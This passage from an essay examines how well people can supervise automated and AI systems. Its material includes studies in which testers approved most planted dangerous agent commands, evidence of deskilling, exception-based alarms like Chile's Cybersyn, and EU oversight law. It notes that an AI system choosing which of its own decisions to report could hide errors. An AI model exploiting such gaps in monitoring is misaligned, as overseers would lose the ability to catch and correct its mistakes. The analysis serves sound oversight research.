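The arithmetic assumes that the supervisor can recognise errors. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence it reviews suggests that people can't do so reliably. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, overrule its good advice, and still rely on it too much after training.

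Green thinks a rule requiring a human overseer can therefore do harm. It reassures the public, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt a faulty algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the front-line worker who approved the decision gets the blame. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show that its overseers can catch errors, and the public would review the case before the agency could go ahead. For the bakery, the town would have to test its supervisors before relying on them, perhaps by planting errors among the decisions they check.

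Anthropic has run a test of that kind with Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which used to ask for permission before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of the requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure proves little on its own. The company then paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session, but about 5 percent after testers had answered 50 or more requests.

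Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught six that it had let through. Having a person review every command after the automated check would therefore have raised the number blocked to 943, and 110 would have got past both.

Anthropic used the study to justify making the automated check the default in August 2026, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so an engineer guarding her own company's records would probably refuse more often. But the drop over a single session is a bad sign for a job that lasts for years. At the testers' average rate, the town's supervisor would catch about one error every four or five working days.

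People reject an AI's proposals much more often when the question is larger. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, against 3 percent of its requests to run a command. Some users who rejected a plan may only have wanted to adjust a detail. Still, reviewing a plan means judging whether it matches what they want, which they know better than anyone, while reviewing a command means judging whether one technical step is safe. This supports giving the public a say over the objective and the rules instead of over each delivery.

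Experienced users already supervise roughly this way. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had stopped approving every step and instead interrupted when something looked wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

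This is probably the best available description of what a competent supervisor does, but it depends on conditions that a town might not have. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction, which only someone who knows the work can do. Mistakes in software are also easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of its agents' actions across all uses were irreversible, whereas a missed insulin delivery can't be undone. People were involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, which are the hardest to supervise. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models, the most capable ones, are becoming harder to oversee.

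### Would people still know how?

A supervisor who overrules a decision has to be able to make a better one, and a town that shuts the system down has to run the bakery itself. People may lose both abilities once machines do the work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software to point out growths on the screen but still did some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. If the software caused the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one in 17 of the later unassisted examinations.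 The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average.

The study wasn't randomised, and the earlier and later patients differed. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. Other differences could have lowered it. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which greatly affects detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result a contested first signal, partly because other measures didn't fall significantly. One of them, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell by a fifth and narrowly missed significance, which fits the main result. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas is a better reason for doubt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

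Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes aviation research showing that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their awareness of the situation, their ability to diagnose a failure, and their judgement about what to do next. Their minds also wander more. By analogy, a retired baker who took over from the machines might still shape a loaf well but not know why the flour had stopped coming. In an economy of linked systems, the town would need the ability to diagnose such failures more than the skill of shaping loaves.

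Two experiments found effects on thinking within a single session, but neither shows what happens over years. In a reading test in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had an AI's help and 83 did not. After the researchers took the AI away, the people who had used it solved 76 percent of the last three problems, and the others solved 89 percent. The AI group also skipped more problems, so part of the difference may come from giving up sooner. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles and found that they asked for help more when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which would explain some of that gap.

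Institutions can lose skills in a similar way. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments under pressure move their analysts from long-term work to the latest crisis and hand more decisions to AI, until nobody is left who could contest those decisions. Rebuilding that expertise would then mean paying people who do the work worse than the machines, just as a town that had closed its last human-run bakery would have to pay new bakers while they learned. Sahoo's simulations put the point of no return at 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and 25 to 35 with some of them, but those figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The argument about rebuilding is stronger than the figures.

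Sahoo proposes accepting some waste on purpose, by protecting the budgets of long-term institutions and requiring people to deliberate on the most important decisions. The town could keep one bakery that people run, and pay more for its loaves so that people could still take over the other bakeries.

### Letting only the exceptions through

If people can't check every decision, a system can send them only the unusual ones. Chile's Project Cybersyn took this approach to a national economy. Its designer, the British management consultant Stafford Beer, wanted factories to run themselves as far as possible. Each factory was to report a few daily figures, such as its output and its stock of raw materials, by telex to a computer in Santiago, which compared them with expected values. Only if the figures were abnormal did the factory's own managers get a warning and a set time to fix the problem.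 If they failed, the alarm would pass to the officials in charge of that industry and then, if necessary, to the national level.

Cybersyn also had an operations room with seven swivel chairs and buttons in the armrests, but the room never got beyond a prototype. The telex network proved more useful. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used it to find out what was running short and to direct the trucks still on the road.

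Such a design lets the supervisor see far more of the errors in the same eight hours. Suppose the alarms pick out 160 decisions a day, including 30 of the 40 errors. The supervisor then sees 30 errors instead of one or two.

She never sees the other ten, though. Cybersyn's alarms went off when a figure departed from the forecast, so a factory that steadily made the wrong thing would not have set one off. Neither would the bakery that sells out of the same 1,000 loaves every Thursday. Whoever sets the thresholds decides what people find out about. In Chile, the factories were at least separate from the computer that monitored them. A networked AI system might both make the decisions and choose which ones to report, so the same misunderstanding could cause an error and keep it from being reported.

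The supervisor could check 120 alarms a day and 40 decisions picked at random from those that raised no alarm. She would then find a hidden error about once every ten working days. That would be too slow to fix the errors, but over a few months it would show that the alarms were missing some. It would be safer still if another organisation had written the alarm software.

People could also decide in advance which decisions the system may make. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes three policies from the debate on autonomous weapons. Under boxed autonomy, people set limits and the machine acts freely inside them. Under denied autonomy, a human fail-safe controls every critical event. Under supervised autonomy, people watch at all times, ready to step in. The figures above are strong evidence against relying on constant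 watching in an economy, but the other two policies would work at scale. The town could let the system move up to 5 percent of a district's flour without asking, and require a person's decision before it stopped anyone's insulin. If only 20 of the 4,000 daily decisions could endanger someone, the supervisor would have 24 minutes for each.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Calvert likewise counts designers, regulators and society among those who control a machine, even though none of them operates it. Their control is slow, but it can cover every decision at once. Because bakeries compete, limits on the system's autonomy would have to apply to all of them.

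### What European law requires

European law already requires that people be able to overrule some AI systems. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and the safety of water and electricity supplies. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust the system too much. Organisations that use a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

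These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so there is little practice to judge them by. As written, they are stricter than most of the rules that Green criticised, because they cover the design of the machine as well as the person watching it. But warning overseers against trusting a machine too much does not show that they can avoid it, and the testers approved the dangerous commands even though they had the authority to refuse.

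Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them seriously. A company might try to comply by having somebody sign each decision, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023 when it ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, is more specific and covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. They need enough competent staff to do this, and those staff must have the power to override the software and be protected from dismissal for doing so. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation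 and a human review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so any national rules are new.

The directive comes closest to the arrangement that the arithmetic supports. It reserves a small number of serious decisions for people, uses complaints to find errors, and protects overseers who overrule the system. But it protects people as workers, and a fully automated economy would have no workers. The AI Act would cover such an economy only in part. A public authority's system for deciding who qualifies for free bread would probably count as high-risk, while a private system that decided how much bread each district got probably would not. To keep the directive's protections, legislators would have to give customers and residents the rights that delivery riders are now getting.

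### Work that people want from a person

Supervising machines would employ few people, and many of them might do it badly. More people could do work that customers value because a person does it. In chess, the standard example, computers have played better than any human for decades, yet people still pay to watch human champions, partly because they want to see a person play.

Nobody knows how large this demand would be. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, guess that people would value 5 to 10 percent of today's economic tasks only if other people did them. They cite research in which people preferred a human provider for services with symbolic value or a link to their own identity, which might include therapy and teaching. But many people who say they want a human haven't yet had a good alternative. In the month-long experiment with AI conversations, participants'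 preference for talking to humans weakened, so today's preferences may overstate the demand.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to such jobs if computers could do any work given enough computing power, and if computing power kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of as it grows, from supplementary work, whose supply can stay fixed without limiting growth. His possible bottlenecks include food and energy production, science, policing and decision making. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, literature, hospitality and the work of judges.

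In the long run, machines take part in all bottleneck work. If people alone could grow food, their limited numbers would eventually hold back everything else, so it would become worthwhile to use computers for farming. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because computers are worth more elsewhere.

People who keep working still earn something because their work saves computing power, but the cost of that computing also limits their pay. If replicating an hour of a waiter's work took $40 of computing, restaurants would switch to machines once waiters charged more than $40. The rest of the economy can grow a thousandfold without raising that limit. If wages and computing each bring in 100 at first, workers receive half of all income. Once computing brings in 10,000, they receive about 1 percent, even though no one's wage has fallen.

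Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without advanced AI and produce what they used to. He grants that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with machines for other scarce resources, such as land. The production web and Korinek's absorption frontier both suggest that the zone would have to.

#### The person or the service

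The model treats a person's work and a machine's as the same product. Restrepo allows that a machine might lack a human touch, but he thinks enough computing power could make up for it. He suggests that few parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor for that reason. This argument is convincing for medicine but much less so for chess, where the customer may be paying to watch a person. In that case, no amount of computing will produce a substitute, and the limit on wages no longer applies.

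Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which includes work that by definition only people can do, leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about pay. They use it to ask whether such work would hold back economic growth, and find that it mostly wouldn't. The same formula can also show how people would divide their spending. In the version they consider realistic, when a good gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total. Suppose human-made goods start at 10 percent of spending and people go on producing the same amount. If machine-made goods become ten times as plentiful, the human share rises to about 23 percent. If they become a thousand times as plentiful, it rises to about 68 percent.

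So human workers could end up with almost none of the economy's income or most of it, depending on whether customers care that a person provides the service. Both models assume that demand comes from people. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI systems own property and spend money, they may not prefer goods and services produced by people.

#### Would these jobs carry any say?

Paid work of this kind would spread control through spending. In the ten-person economy where one person has 910 and the others have 10 each, the rich person buys 91 of the 100 hours of oven time. If that person pays the nine others 50 each to play music, the nine have 540 between them and can buy 54 of the hours, so they decide more than half of what the bakery makes. This lasts only as long as the rich person still wants to pay for their music.

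They would have little power to bargain for more. If the nine musicians went on strike, the rich person would go without music for the evening, but the ovens would go on baking. Restrepo writes that in such a world people "would not be missed", whereas today the economy would collapse if half of them stopped working. A popular singer could still use her fame to campaign against the data centre, but her influence would come from her audience.

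Restrepo lists judges' work as supplementary, so it could stay human. Unlike the other people in his examples, a judge can order a bakery to restore a household's supply or reveal how it sets its weights. Jurors, auditors and elected representatives could have similar powers. People might want humans in these posts for the same reason they want human chess players, and also because a person can answer to them for the result. The law gives these officials their power, so they would keep it even if production never needed their work, as long as somebody still enforced the law.

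But Restrepo lists decision making as a bottleneck, so the same model predicts that machines will come to do it. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that if people have to fill key decision-making roles, human judgement could limit how fast the economy grows. A town that reserved important decisions for people would therefore give up some output.

The loss would be small if people decided only a few things. A court that had to approve all 4,000 decisions a day would have three minutes per case, like the supervisor. If it instead heard only appeals from households and challenges to the system's objective, it could spend a week on each case while the ovens kept running.
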